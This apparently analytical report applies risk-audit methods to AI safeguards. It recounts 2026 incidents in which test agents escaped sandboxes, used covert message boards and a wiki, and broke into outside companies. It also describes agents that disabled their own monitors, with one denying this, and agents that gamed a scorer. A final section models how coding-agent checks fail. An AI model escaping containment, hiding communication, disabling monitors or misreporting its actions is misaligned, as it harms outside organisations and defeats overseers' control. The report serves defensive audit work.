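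Carlucci and colleagues decided against using bowties because, they argue, bowties trace accidents to failed components and assume a clear triggering event, whereas a company could lose control of an AI gradually. *Current State of Bow Tie Risk Assessment Method*, an abstract published by AIChE, describes the bowtie as a summary of the controls an organisation relies on, whatever the causal mechanisms, and rejects the idea that it must assume a simple chain of causes.

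Both positions are reasonable. An analyst can put gradual drift on a bowtie as an escalation factor, but only after someone has discovered it, and STPA and FRAM are better suited to discovering it. An auditor could therefore use STPA to find scenarios and a bowtie to show which barriers apply to each. Frempong-Kore and colleagues worked in a similar order at the dam. They first used HAZOP, in which analysts consider what would happen if each signal were missing, too high, too low or reversed. They then put the problems they found on the left of their bowtie.

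### Where to draw the system boundary

The results of both methods depend on what the analyst counts as part of the system. Carlucci and colleagues draw the boundary around the AI company. If someone steals a model, the company's loss of intellectual property is inside the boundary, but any harm the thief does to other people is outside it. They excluded society's losses because they thought including them would make the analysis too diffuse to be useful. An auditor working for a government would need a wider boundary.

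The level of detail also matters, because a box drawn around several parts of a system can hide a dependency between them. *Engineering a Safer World*, a post on applying Leveson's ideas to loss of control of AI, points out that an analyst can zoom in on one part or draw a bigger box around several. The STPA diagram assigns all monitoring to the oversight team, so it cannot show that the AI monitor and the agent may share blind spots. The same researchers' STECA model has 15 controllers and lists the AI monitor separately from the people who review its warnings. If one box contains two safeguards, an auditor should split the box before deciding whether the safeguards are independent.

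The analyst has to make a similar choice about a bowtie's top event. DASA's *Chapter 14 Annex D*, guidance from Australia's defence aviation regulator, recommends choosing an unsafe state, such as an engine failure, that has not yet become an accident. It adds that one hazard can lead to several top events, each with its own bowtie.

The top event in the AI example seems to come too late. Human oversight appears on the right of the diagram, as a way to limit harm after people have lost effective control, but it may no longer work by then. Choosing an earlier top event, such as "the agent takes an action that nobody authorised", would leave time for oversight and shutdown to help. "The AI pursues its own goals" would then move from the consequences to the causes.

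### Scenarios that nobody imagined

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, argues that without a systematic method, nobody can be highly confident that they have found every significant risk. But systematic methods can miss risks too. *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a message on a safety engineers' mailing list, describes how Daniel Jackson analysed an example from Leveson's book with a different method and found problems that STPA had missed. Another engineer then found some that Jackson seemed to have missed.

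STPA's four questions prompt analysts to consider every command in the control structure, but don't help them find a command or controller they left out. The answers also depend on judgement. Carlucci and colleagues link a late shutdown to H-4 but not to H-6, the hazard that the agent works faster than people can detect problems and intervene, although H-6 seems to fit better. They link neither hazard to a shutdown that never happens. They expect that other analysts would produce different control structures and hazards, and they warn that using a language model may have influenced which scenarios they considered. An auditor could check for such differences by having two teams work separately and comparing their lists.

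A bowtie has fewer prompts, so it depends even more on what the people who draw it already know. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), researchers asked developers of AI agents to fill in bowties. Each developer chose a risk they had already tried to reduce. This is a sensible way to learn how developers handle known risks, but it would not reveal a risk they had overlooked.

### Neither method gives a probability

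A standard bowtie doesn't show how likely each path through it is. Johnson and colleagues report that some companies tried scoring their barriers with numbers but gave up because the scoring systems became complicated and staff could manipulate them. Johnson and colleagues recommend colours instead, such as green for a barrier in working order, yellow for one that partly works and white for one with no current data. An auditor can still add probabilities to a bowtie, because it is built from a fault tree and an event tree, but has to account for any dependence between the barriers.

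STPA offers no such starting point. Carlucci and colleagues do not even rank their scenarios, because they lack data and think estimates would look more reliable than they are. They note that no catastrophic loss of control has happened, although Anthropic has reported smaller cases in which its Mythos Preview model got around restrictions. Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios without estimates cannot support decisions about trade-offs. They suggest using structured expert judgement where data are scarce and updating it as evidence arrives.

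For some scenarios, a company could collect the evidence itself. It could run 50 shutdown drills at random times, using harmless test changes, and record whether each shutdown came before the change would have entered the shared code. If 10 came too late, the estimated chance of a late shutdown for changes that the monitoring detects would be 20%. It would need to repeat the drills after each model upgrade. Carlucci and colleagues recommend tracking similar figures, including the time from alert to intervention and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer. They recommend publishing only summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence, since the details could help an attacker.

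## The 2026 breaches from AI test environments

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its test records and found that its Claude models had broken into three other organisations since April. AI companies run such tests to learn whether a model could carry out cyberattacks. Both companies had left some of their usual safeguards off and were relying on their test environments to keep the agents away from real systems.

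### OpenAI's test environment

OpenAI published a technical report on the breach in August 2026. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated workspace with no direct connection to the internet. Agents installed software through a package service inside OpenAI's research network so that they would not have to contact public sites.

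On 8 July, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the package service and reached the internet. There they found exposed login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the company's live systems. Nobody had told them to do this. According to OpenAI, they were trying to solve the test, and the hardest tasks gave them the most reason to look elsewhere. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board they had set up in the package service.

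The table covers the safeguards in the test environment and those that OpenAI normally uses in its products.

| Safeguard | Boundary it protects | State during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity filters | Between dangerous requests and the model | Switched off |
| Product instructions telling the model to stay within bounds | None (they steer its choices) | Absent |
| Review of risky actions by a second model | Between a proposed action and its execution | Absent |
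| Monitor that reads agents' reasoning | None (it raises an alarm) | Mostly absent from research work |
| Sandbox | Between an agent and the machine it runs on | Failed on 9 July |
| Separate workspaces | Between one agent and another | Failed from May |
| Network controls | Between the research network and the internet | Blocked a direct attempt, but failed at the package service |
| Security alerts and on-call staff | Boundaries throughout the research network | Raised alerts, but staff did not stop the tests in time |

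Two of the failures in the lower half of the table involved the package service. The agents had separate workspaces, but they could all leave messages in the service. When the network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, the agent got out through the service. A fault tree for "an agent reaches the internet" would therefore have included "flaw in the package service" as a minimal cut set with one event. The agents did not need to break out of a sandbox first, since some had reached the internet the day before the sandbox breakout.

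OpenAI had intended the service as a safeguard because it reduced direct contact with outside sites. The company now says every security objective needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls".

### Warnings before the breach

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
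- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after the package service had crashed, staff found that agents had gained administrator's control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

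Detection worked on 27 June, but the decision that followed was wrong. On 5 July staff did act, but they fixed the flaws the agents had already used, and the agents found another. The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July, and agents reached the internet through it less than two days later.

OpenAI noticed the next suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended, and connected it to Hugging Face the following day. Hugging Face had already detected the attack and announced it on 16 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed some of the warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

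There is little independent evidence about the earliest warnings. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, while Redwood Research's edition (2026) gives the scope as 26 June to 13 July, and neither period includes May.

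Outside researchers uncovered one more incident from that month. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) describes an environment that was supposed to let agents read the internet but not write to it. The agents found they could write to a little-used German wiki for programmers and turned it into another message board. The Next Web reports that no automated monitoring caught this, and that OpenAI knew about it but did not disclose it. After the researchers published their findings in September, OpenAI promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

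### Safeguards switched off for testing

Testers have a good reason to switch off filters when they test a model for dangerous abilities. A filter that blocks the model's attempts can make a dangerous model look harmless. But the sandbox and network controls then have to contain the model without the filters' help. An auditor therefore needs a separate coverage matrix for the test, just as an analyst doing a LOPA decides separately for each scenario which barriers to credit.

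A monitor that only watches the agents need not affect their scores, so its absence is harder to justify than the absence of filters. OpenAI already had a monitor that read agents' reasoning, but had used it mainly for internal coding work. The company says the monitor's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI also tested two of its product safeguards after the incident. In preliminary experiments, a second model reviewing the agents' actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run tested. Agents given the product's instructions and software were over 100 times less likely to break into systems outside the test. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it ran the tests, and it has not shown that the safeguards would work as well against a new kind of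 misbehaviour.

Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when there are many agents. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, puts the number of agents involved at about 1,200. Suppose that half of them would attempt a break-in without the product's instructions, and 1 in 200 would with them. If the agents act independently, the chance that at least one makes an attempt is

$$1 - 0.995^{1200} \approx 0.998.$$

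One agent can be enough to cause a breach, since these agents shared what they found. The product's instructions would reduce the number of attempts, but OpenAI would still need a sandbox that withstands the remaining ones.

Other companies' internal tests may have similar gaps. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports a briefing by Alan Chan of GovAI, who said that models inside the companies often run without internal safeguards. He called this "potentially a factor" in some recent incidents but did not say which ones.

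### Anthropic's three breaches

Anthropic began checking its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) confirms that all three of its breaches involved the test environment of Irregular, which provides cybersecurity tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, internet access was available without either company knowing, so Claude could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment.

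The filters and monitoring that Anthropic uses for its public models were off, but the three models still had their safety training. They differed in how they responded to signs that their targets were real.

| Model | Test runs | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Recognised that the system was real, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation |
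| Internal research model | 1 | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The internal model broke into a company's application before it stopped. Safety training therefore did not prevent a breach in any of the six runs, though it limited the harm in one. Anthropic sees a possible sign that newer models behave better, but cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

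The false belief that the tests had no internet access weakened several safeguards at once. Anthropic says that leaving its usual filters off is safe only if the test is properly contained. It adds that a test with only fictional targets can look low-risk, which may explain why nobody was watching the records as the tests ran. Claude's instructions also said there was no internet access, so Claude had a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. In a fault tree, "the test has internet access and nobody knows" would appear under the branches for containment, monitoring and the model's own judgement.

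An outside safeguard limited the harm in the Mythos 5 case. Claude had published a harmful software package on a public site. The site's security system removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 systems had run it.

Anthropic found the six runs among 141,006 that it reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. To calculate a miss rate, an auditor would need to count only the runs that had an open connection to the internet, and most may not have had one. If only 600 did, the models broke into real systems in 1% of them.

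### A shared testing supplier

Irregular was also involved in incidents at other companies. Meta has blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for a breach in one of its tests, and Google's case also arose in an Irregular test. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI has said incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute were separate from the Hugging Face breach.

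The Hugging Face breach began in OpenAI's own research network, so Irregular's involvement does not explain every case. OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw to get out, while Anthropic's had an open connection. Both companies tested models without their usual filters and monitoring.

A shared supplier may be a common cause of the incidents, but its involvement alone does not prove this. A supplier that runs most of the industry's outside cybersecurity tests would appear in most of the incidents even if its work were no worse than anyone else's. Anthropic describes a misunderstanding between two companies, which could happen separately with each client. The link would be much stronger if Irregular had copied a standard configuration from one client's test to another. Similarly, the Buncefield investigators knew that one contractor looked after both the gauge and the switch, but they also had to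 find out what its staff had misunderstood.

An auditor should therefore ask each company which settings it received from Irregular, who was responsible for blocking internet access and how anyone checked the block. If the answers match, one fix could protect several companies. The incidents would also be weaker evidence about the models, because one faulty setup could have caused breaches at several companies and made the problem look more widespread than it is.

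Anthropic could have caught the problem without knowing anything about Irregular's other clients. It now says that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests, and monitoring the tests live, would have helped reveal the fault sooner. Checking the routes tests the boundary itself, so it would work whichever company had made the mistake.

### Monitors that agents can alter

On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed that two agents had weakened the monitoring meant to detect their misbehaviour. Both were doing internal coding work.

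On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off automatic alerts to the security team. A member of staff had told it not to send Slack messages, and it applied this instruction to the alerts as well. In the other case, which OpenAI dates to 6 October, a GPT-6 Astra agent was moving a program to a new system and removed its monitor to match an existing version. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the agent then denied this to the user.

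OpenAI says both agents considered whether to preserve the monitoring, but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* notes that neither of the two main incidents harmed an outside website or service.

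An audit should record this as a dependency, because the monitor works only if the agent leaves it alone. Suppose that a working monitor misses 5% of unauthorised actions, and that agents disable it in 1 job in 100. If disabling the monitor has nothing to do with taking unauthorised actions, the miss rate rises only slightly:

$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.05 \approx 0.06.$$

But an agent that oversteps its instructions in one way may be more likely to do so in another. If agents disable the monitor in 30% of the jobs in which they do something unauthorised, the miss rate is

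$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.05 = 0.335.$$

The monitor could still be off in only 1 job in 100 overall, as long as unauthorised actions are rare. A company that tracked only the overall figure would badly underestimate the problem.

It therefore matters why the agents weakened the monitoring system. Clearer instructions might solve most of the problem if the agents were overzealous in following instructions, but if they tend to avoid being monitored, the monitor is most likely to be missing when the company needs it. OpenAI says it does not "yet have a satisfying explanation for this behaviour", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. The company is testing whether its agents tend to avoid monitoring and is making the monitoring harder to disable.

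One remedy is to raise an alarm whenever a monitor stops reporting. The alarm has to run somewhere the agent cannot change, or it will have the same weakness as the monitor. The Astra case shows that asking the agent is not an adequate check.

A similar dependency appeared in July, when agents obtained credentials for a monitoring tool's sensors less than three hours after the tool alerted OpenAI on the 19th. Agents had also tried to alter the records of their actions, but OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors use. By that account, those logs were a better safeguard than the October monitors because the agents did not manage to change them.

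### Changes after the breaches

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and removed the package service from its test environments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company then paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) and all tests in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. This increases the computing power needed to run the monitored models by an estimated 20%.

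The monitoring system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding a serious concern. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity, which could therefore continue for an hour after detection. On 11 July, 29 minutes passed between the agents uploading the file for their first successful intrusion and sharing the Hugging Face credentials it gave them. Detecting the intrusion itself would leave too little time, so the system has to detect the preparations for it. OpenAI is also developing a way to end a test automatically if staff do not respond.

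Tests involving high-risk code now have two layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and another around the wider computer cluster. An auditor would want to know whether the same administrator account can change both. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, says the company has strengthened containment with offline environments and used its strongest models to test the boundaries. By then the company had disclosed another escape, in September, and paused training for a second time.

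Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. It has promised to expand its monitoring of test records and check its suppliers more rigorously. It considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had wrong information about its situation. This fairly describes the initial mistake but fits the Opus 4.7 runs less well, since that model continued after recognising that the system was real.

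David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI before leaving the company, argued that AI developers have far less redundancy than nuclear power or aviation. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that he also cited a "kill switch" that failed to stop an agent. If the switch is the last safeguard after monitoring raises an alarm, a company needs to test the switch and the monitoring together.

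### Safety cases for training runs

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September), OpenAI proposed extending the idea to training. It wants to require structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or reactors.

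The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the proposed guidelines, which have three parts.

| Part | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Alignment training | Remove faulty tasks; avoid rewarding cheating; track whether models recognise that they are being tested |
| Containment | Strengthen sandboxes and networks; attack them with models taken from the training run; test every service that agents can reach |
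| Monitoring | Watch for misbehaviour live; alert on-call staff and pause the run automatically; keep records that nobody can alter |

Several measures in the guidelines address failures from July. For example, testing every service that agents can reach would include a package service. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the company's internal use of finished models. The October incidents happened during internal coding work, so a safety case for training would not have covered them.

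The guidelines do address one dependency between alignment training and monitoring. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can detect a plan to cheat if the model writes it down. If training penalises the model for writing such plans, it may learn to leave them out and cheat anyway. OpenAI therefore recommends that the automated graders used in training should not have access to the model's reasoning.

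This rule makes the problem less likely, but a company still has to measure whether it has occurred. Suppose agents attempt 100 unauthorised actions in a million test runs and the monitor misses 10% of them, so 10 go unnoticed. After further training, agents make only 20 attempts, but their reasoning reveals less and the monitor misses 60%, so 12 go unnoticed. The alignment team would report a fivefold improvement, and the monitoring team might see no change if it kept using its old test cases, but the two safeguards together would have become slightly worse.

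A safety case should therefore estimate the chance that all three safeguards fail on the same attempt:

$$P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{monitor misses} \mid \text{attempt}) \times P(\text{containment fails} \mid \text{attempt, monitor misses}).$$

The second factor requires test cases from the newly trained model. The third may be high if an agent skilled enough to hide its intentions is also good at finding flaws in a sandbox. The measures the Indian Express describes would test the safeguards separately, but they do not include a count of attempts that get past all of them.

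OpenAI went further on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company acknowledged that monitoring depends on how much a model's reasoning and actions reveal, and said it measures this during training and before deployment. It also said it evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient at each stage. An outside auditor would need the results of a joint test to check that claim. OpenAI could place a harmless target outside the sandbox, run the newest model against all the safeguards, and publish how many attempts each safeguard missed and how many got past them all. It would have to repeat the test as training changed the model.

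Such a test could still miss some ways out. OpenAI uses its own strongest models to look for ways out of its sandboxes, and the model being trained may later become more capable than the models that did the testing.

### What hindsight makes look easier

The warnings before the Hugging Face breach probably look clearer when listed together than they did at the time. On 27 June, the on-call staff saw a cybersecurity test producing what looked like an attack, and such tests are meant to produce roughly that kind of activity. To judge the staff's decision fairly, an auditor would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand the significance of the message board. One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack had come as a surprise.

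The agents' aims were also unclear at first. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. A month later, Greenblatt wrote that within four hours they had found a universal way to cheat, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. An auditor working from the first account might have recommended hiding the answers better, which would not have prevented the cheating Greenblatt described. Even the later account is uncertain, because Chan called the AI tools used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable".

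METR wants independent experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents acting against users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results. Disclosure can also help other companies find their own problems. Anthropic did not notice its breaches for up to three months, until OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. If OpenAI had disclosed the wiki incident in May, other companies might have started checking sooner.

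OpenAI could have seen some of the danger before it resumed the tests on 7 July. It knew by 5 July that agents had taken control of the package service, and it could have asked what would stop them if they did it again. The filters were off and the reasoning monitor did not cover most research work, so the company would have had to rely largely on the same security alerts that had not led it to stop the test on 27 June.

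## A full audit of a coding agent, worked through

An invented company runs a booking website and uses an AI coding agent to fix bugs and maintain its servers. All its figures are also invented, to keep the arithmetic simple. Published measurements can show whether some of them are realistic.

The auditor works through nine steps:

1. Mark the boundaries that a failure would have to cross.
2. List the failure pathways.
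3. Fill in the coverage matrix, with the evidence for each cell.
4. Record what each safeguard depends on.
5. Find the minimal cut sets.
6. Calculate how often a dangerous action gets past everything.
7. Rank the possible repairs.
8. Test the matrix in a copy of the system.
9. Decide which changes will require a new audit.

### Boundaries and pathways

The agent edits code in its own workspace. It can also run commands on the company's servers, download software and merge finished changes into the code that runs the website. The auditor marks four boundaries and finds one pathway across each.

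| Boundary | Failure pathway |
|---|---|
| Between the agent and the live database | The agent destroys production data |
| Between the company's network and the internet | The agent sends secrets outside |
| Between the agent's workspace and the website's code | The agent merges a harmful change |
| Between the agent and the system that watches it | The agent alters its own monitoring |

To look for missing rows, the auditor compares the list with another company's experience. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic check on commands from its coding agent, Claude Code. The check has more than 20 default rules about what to block, including destroying data, sending it outside, skipping review and disabling logging, so they cover all four pathways on the list. Anthropic's internal log of misbehaviour also includes an agent that tried to alter the structure of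 a production database and another that uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster.

Anthropic attributes these logged cases to overeager agents that went further than the user intended. The figures in this audit apply to overeagerness and honest mistakes. If an attacker could plant instructions in something the agent reads, each pathway would need a second row with its own evidence.

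### Filling in the matrix

The company has six safeguards. Command rules block any command that matches a list of dangerous patterns. Two language models, judges A and B, check each command that the rules allow. Judge A holds any command it classifies as dangerous until a human reviewer decides whether to allow it, and judge B blocks any that it classifies as dangerous itself. A network allowlist limits which outside sites the agent can contact, and the company backs up its database every night.

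| Pathway | Rules | Judge A | Judge B | Reviewer | Allowlist | Backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production data destroyed | Shown | Shown | Shown | Assumed | | Limits harm; designed |
| Secrets sent outside | Designed | Designed | Designed | Assumed | Shown for unlisted sites | |
| Harmful change merged | | Designed | Designed | Assumed | | |
| Monitoring altered | | | | | | |

The company ran both judges on the same 400 destructive commands. Each missed 40, a miss rate of 0.10, and 20 commands got past both. It tested the rules on a separate set of 200 commands, and they missed 26, a miss rate of 0.13. Nobody has tested the reviewer, but the company guesses that the reviewer would miss 1 dangerous command in 5 when reading commands without a warning.

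The agent's instructions also forbid it to touch production data. The auditor does not give them a column, because they may make dangerous attempts rarer but cannot stop one that the agent makes. Fortune (2025) reports that an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database during a declared code freeze, which was meant to prevent any changes.

The allowlist's entry covers only unlisted sites because the agent needs some outside sites for its work. One is a code-sharing site where the company keeps private projects and anyone can publish public ones. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an incident at Anthropic in which Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The automatic check stopped it. An allowlist that approved the whole site would have let the report through.

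The last row is empty because the monitoring settings are in a file in the agent's workspace, and none of the checks apply to file edits there. Claude Code makes a similar exception for edits inside a project, because people can review them later. The exception is reasonable for ordinary code, but an auditor should find out what else is in the folder.

It is clear without a calculation that any attempt to alter the monitoring will succeed. The company should move the settings to an account that the agent cannot change and add an alarm for when the monitor stops reporting. It should make these repairs first because they take little work and because it could otherwise overlook failures on the other three pathways.

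### What the safeguards depend on

The matrix suggests that four safeguards can prevent the destruction of production data. The auditor now records what each of them needs.

| Safeguard | Needs |
|---|---|
| Command rules | Gateway |
| Judge A | Gateway; instructions shared with judge B |
| Judge B | Gateway; instructions shared with judge A |
| Reviewer | Gateway; a warning from judge A |

The gateway is the program that passes each command to the checks and enforces their decisions. About 1% of the time it is overloaded and fails open, meaning it lets every command through.

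Let $G$ stand for the gateway failing open, and $R$, $A$ and $B$ for a miss by the rules and by each judge. $H$ means that the reviewer reads a dangerous command and fails to stop it. The command gets past the reviewer if $H$ happens or if judge A gives no warning, so the database is destroyed if

$$G + R \times A \times B \times (A + H)$$

happens. As in the reactor example, "or" is a plus sign and "and" is multiplication. Any case that includes $A$ already satisfies the bracket, so this reduces to two minimal cut sets:

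$$G + (R \times A \times B).$$

$H$ no longer appears because a command that judge A misses never reaches the reviewer, however careful they are. The gateway is therefore a cut set by itself.

### From 0.00026 to 0.0164

Multiplying the four miss rates gives

$$0.13 \times 0.10 \times 0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.00026,$$

or about 1 destructive command in 3,800. The dependencies raise this figure in three steps.

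| Dependency added | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00026 |
| The judges jointly miss 0.05, instead of 0.01 | 0.0013 |
| The reviewer sees only what judge A flags | 0.0065 |
| The gateway fails open 1% of the time | 0.0164 |

The last line is

$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.13 \times 0.05 \approx 0.0164.$$

About 1 destructive command in 61 gets through, some 63 times as many as multiplication predicts.

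The gateway's effect on the total depends on when the auditor adds it. In the table's order, it raises the total by a factor of only 2.5, the smallest increase. If the auditor adds it first, the share rises from 0.00026 to 0.0103, a factor of 39. The repairs therefore need their own calculation.

The result relies on two assumptions. One is that the rules fail independently of the judges, which the company cannot check because it tested them on different commands. In the worst case, the rules would miss everything that both judges miss, and 0.0595 of destructive commands would get through. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions* (2026) gives some support for independence. In its test, which used errors planted in the work of clinical AI agents, a rule-based checker caught 71% and a majority of the language-model judges caught 87%. If the two checks failed independently, together they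 would miss 0.29 × 0.13, or 3.8%. They missed 3%, with a margin of error from 2% to 5%. But those were planted clinical errors, and the company still needs to test its own rules and judges on the same commands.

The other assumption is that the reviewer never releases a dangerous command that judge A has flagged. If the reviewer released 1 in 5 of these commands, the total would rise only to 0.0177, because judge B could still block them. If a release also overrode judge B, the total would be 0.0396. The auditor should therefore check what the "approve" button does.

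### How good is the human reviewer?

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands. The share they stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check stopped 89% of the same commands.

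The company needs to know how often a reviewer stops commands that the automatic checks miss. Anthropic's check let through 116 of the commands, and the testers stopped 6 of those, or about 5%. The reviewer's miss rate may therefore be closer to 0.95 than to the company's guess of 0.20.

The study may be too pessimistic about the company's reviewer. The testers were not protecting their own code, and they had other work to do. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents, so people can be more critical when a question seems worth their attention. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing manual approval with its own product. The company should plant harmless test commands in its reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer approves.

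### Ranking the repairs

The company considers two repairs. It could make the gateway fail closed, blocking every command during an outage. It could also give the reviewer an independent feed that includes commands judge A has not flagged, though the gateway would still have to enforce the reviewer's decisions.

| Repair | Reviewer misses 0.20 | Reviewer misses 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0164 | 0.0164 |
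| Gateway fails closed | 0.0065 | 0.0065 |
| Independent feed | 0.0113 | 0.0161 |
| Both | 0.0013 | 0.0062 |

The gateway repair gives 0.13 × 0.05, or 0.0065. An outage does not reduce this further, because the agent will probably retry a blocked command once the gateway recovers. With a reviewer who misses 1 in 5, the feed alone gives

$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.13 \times 0.05 \times 0.20 \approx 0.0113.$$

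With both repairs, the share is 0.0065 × 0.20, or 0.0013.

Repairing the gateway should come first. If the reviewer misses 1 in 5, the feed removes less than a third of the risk while the gateway still fails open. After the repair, it removes four-fifths of the remaining risk. If the reviewer is as poor as Anthropic's testers, the feed is hardly worth adding before or after the repair. It would also give the reviewer far more to read, which could make their miss rate worse.

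Failing closed has a drawback too. If the gateway is down 1% of the time, the agent will be idle for about seven hours a month. Engineers who find this annoying may try to work around the gateway, so the company should also make it more reliable.

Reactor engineers have two standard ways to rank components, which *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) calls risk reduction worth and risk achievement worth. For risk reduction worth, the auditor can ask here how far the total of 0.0164 would fall if a safeguard never failed, which helps to choose improvements. For risk achievement worth, the auditor can ask how far the total would rise if the company lost the safeguard, which identifies the safeguards that most need to stay reliable.

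| Component | Never fails | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 0.0065 | 1 |
| Command rules | 0.0100 | 0.0595 |
| Judge A | 0.0100 | 0.0229 |
| Judge B | 0.0100 | 0.0229 |
| Reviewer | 0.0164 | 0.0164 |

Losing both judges would raise the total to 0.139, more than eight times the present figure, but losing either one alone raises it by only about 40%. A manager who wanted to save money and assessed the judges separately might therefore consider each of them dispensable. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the head of America's nuclear regulator, warns that a group of components can be important even if none of its members is. Where possible, the committee prefers to calculate how each option changes the total risk, which takes a few minutes in a system this small.

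### Changing the joint miss rate

The judges' joint miss rate of 0.05 comes from only 20 misses in 400 commands, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.08. The next table shows the repairs recalculated with the reviewer's miss rate at 0.20. The judges fail independently in its first row and always miss the same commands in its last.

| Joint miss rate | No repair | Gateway fails closed | Independent feed | Both |
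|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0113 | 0.0013 | 0.0103 | 0.0003 |
| 0.03 | 0.0139 | 0.0039 | 0.0108 | 0.0008 |
| 0.05 | 0.0164 | 0.0065 | 0.0113 | 0.0013 |
| 0.08 | 0.0203 | 0.0104 | 0.0121 | 0.0021 |
| 0.10 | 0.0229 | 0.0130 | 0.0126 | 0.0026 |

Even with independent judges, the original estimate of 0.00026 is more than 40 times too low. The gateway is the better single repair unless the joint miss rate is above about 0.096, so the company can order that work without waiting for a larger test.

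It cannot yet tell whether the two repairs are enough. Suppose it will accept at most 1 destructive command in 1,000 getting through. The two repairs together meet this limit only if the joint miss rate is below about 0.038, and that figure is within the range of uncertainty. A larger test of the judges would therefore be worth paying for.

The gateway's failure rate also affects the ranking. If the gateway failed open less than about 0.5% of the time, the feed would be the better first repair, assuming the reviewer misses only 1 in 5. The company should measure the outages from its logs and check whether they tend to happen during large maintenance jobs, when destructive commands are more likely.

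### Where backups enter

Backups do not appear in any of these figures because they cannot prevent the agent from destroying the database. They affect what happens afterwards, so the auditor adds them as a branch after the event, as on the right-hand side of a bowtie diagram.

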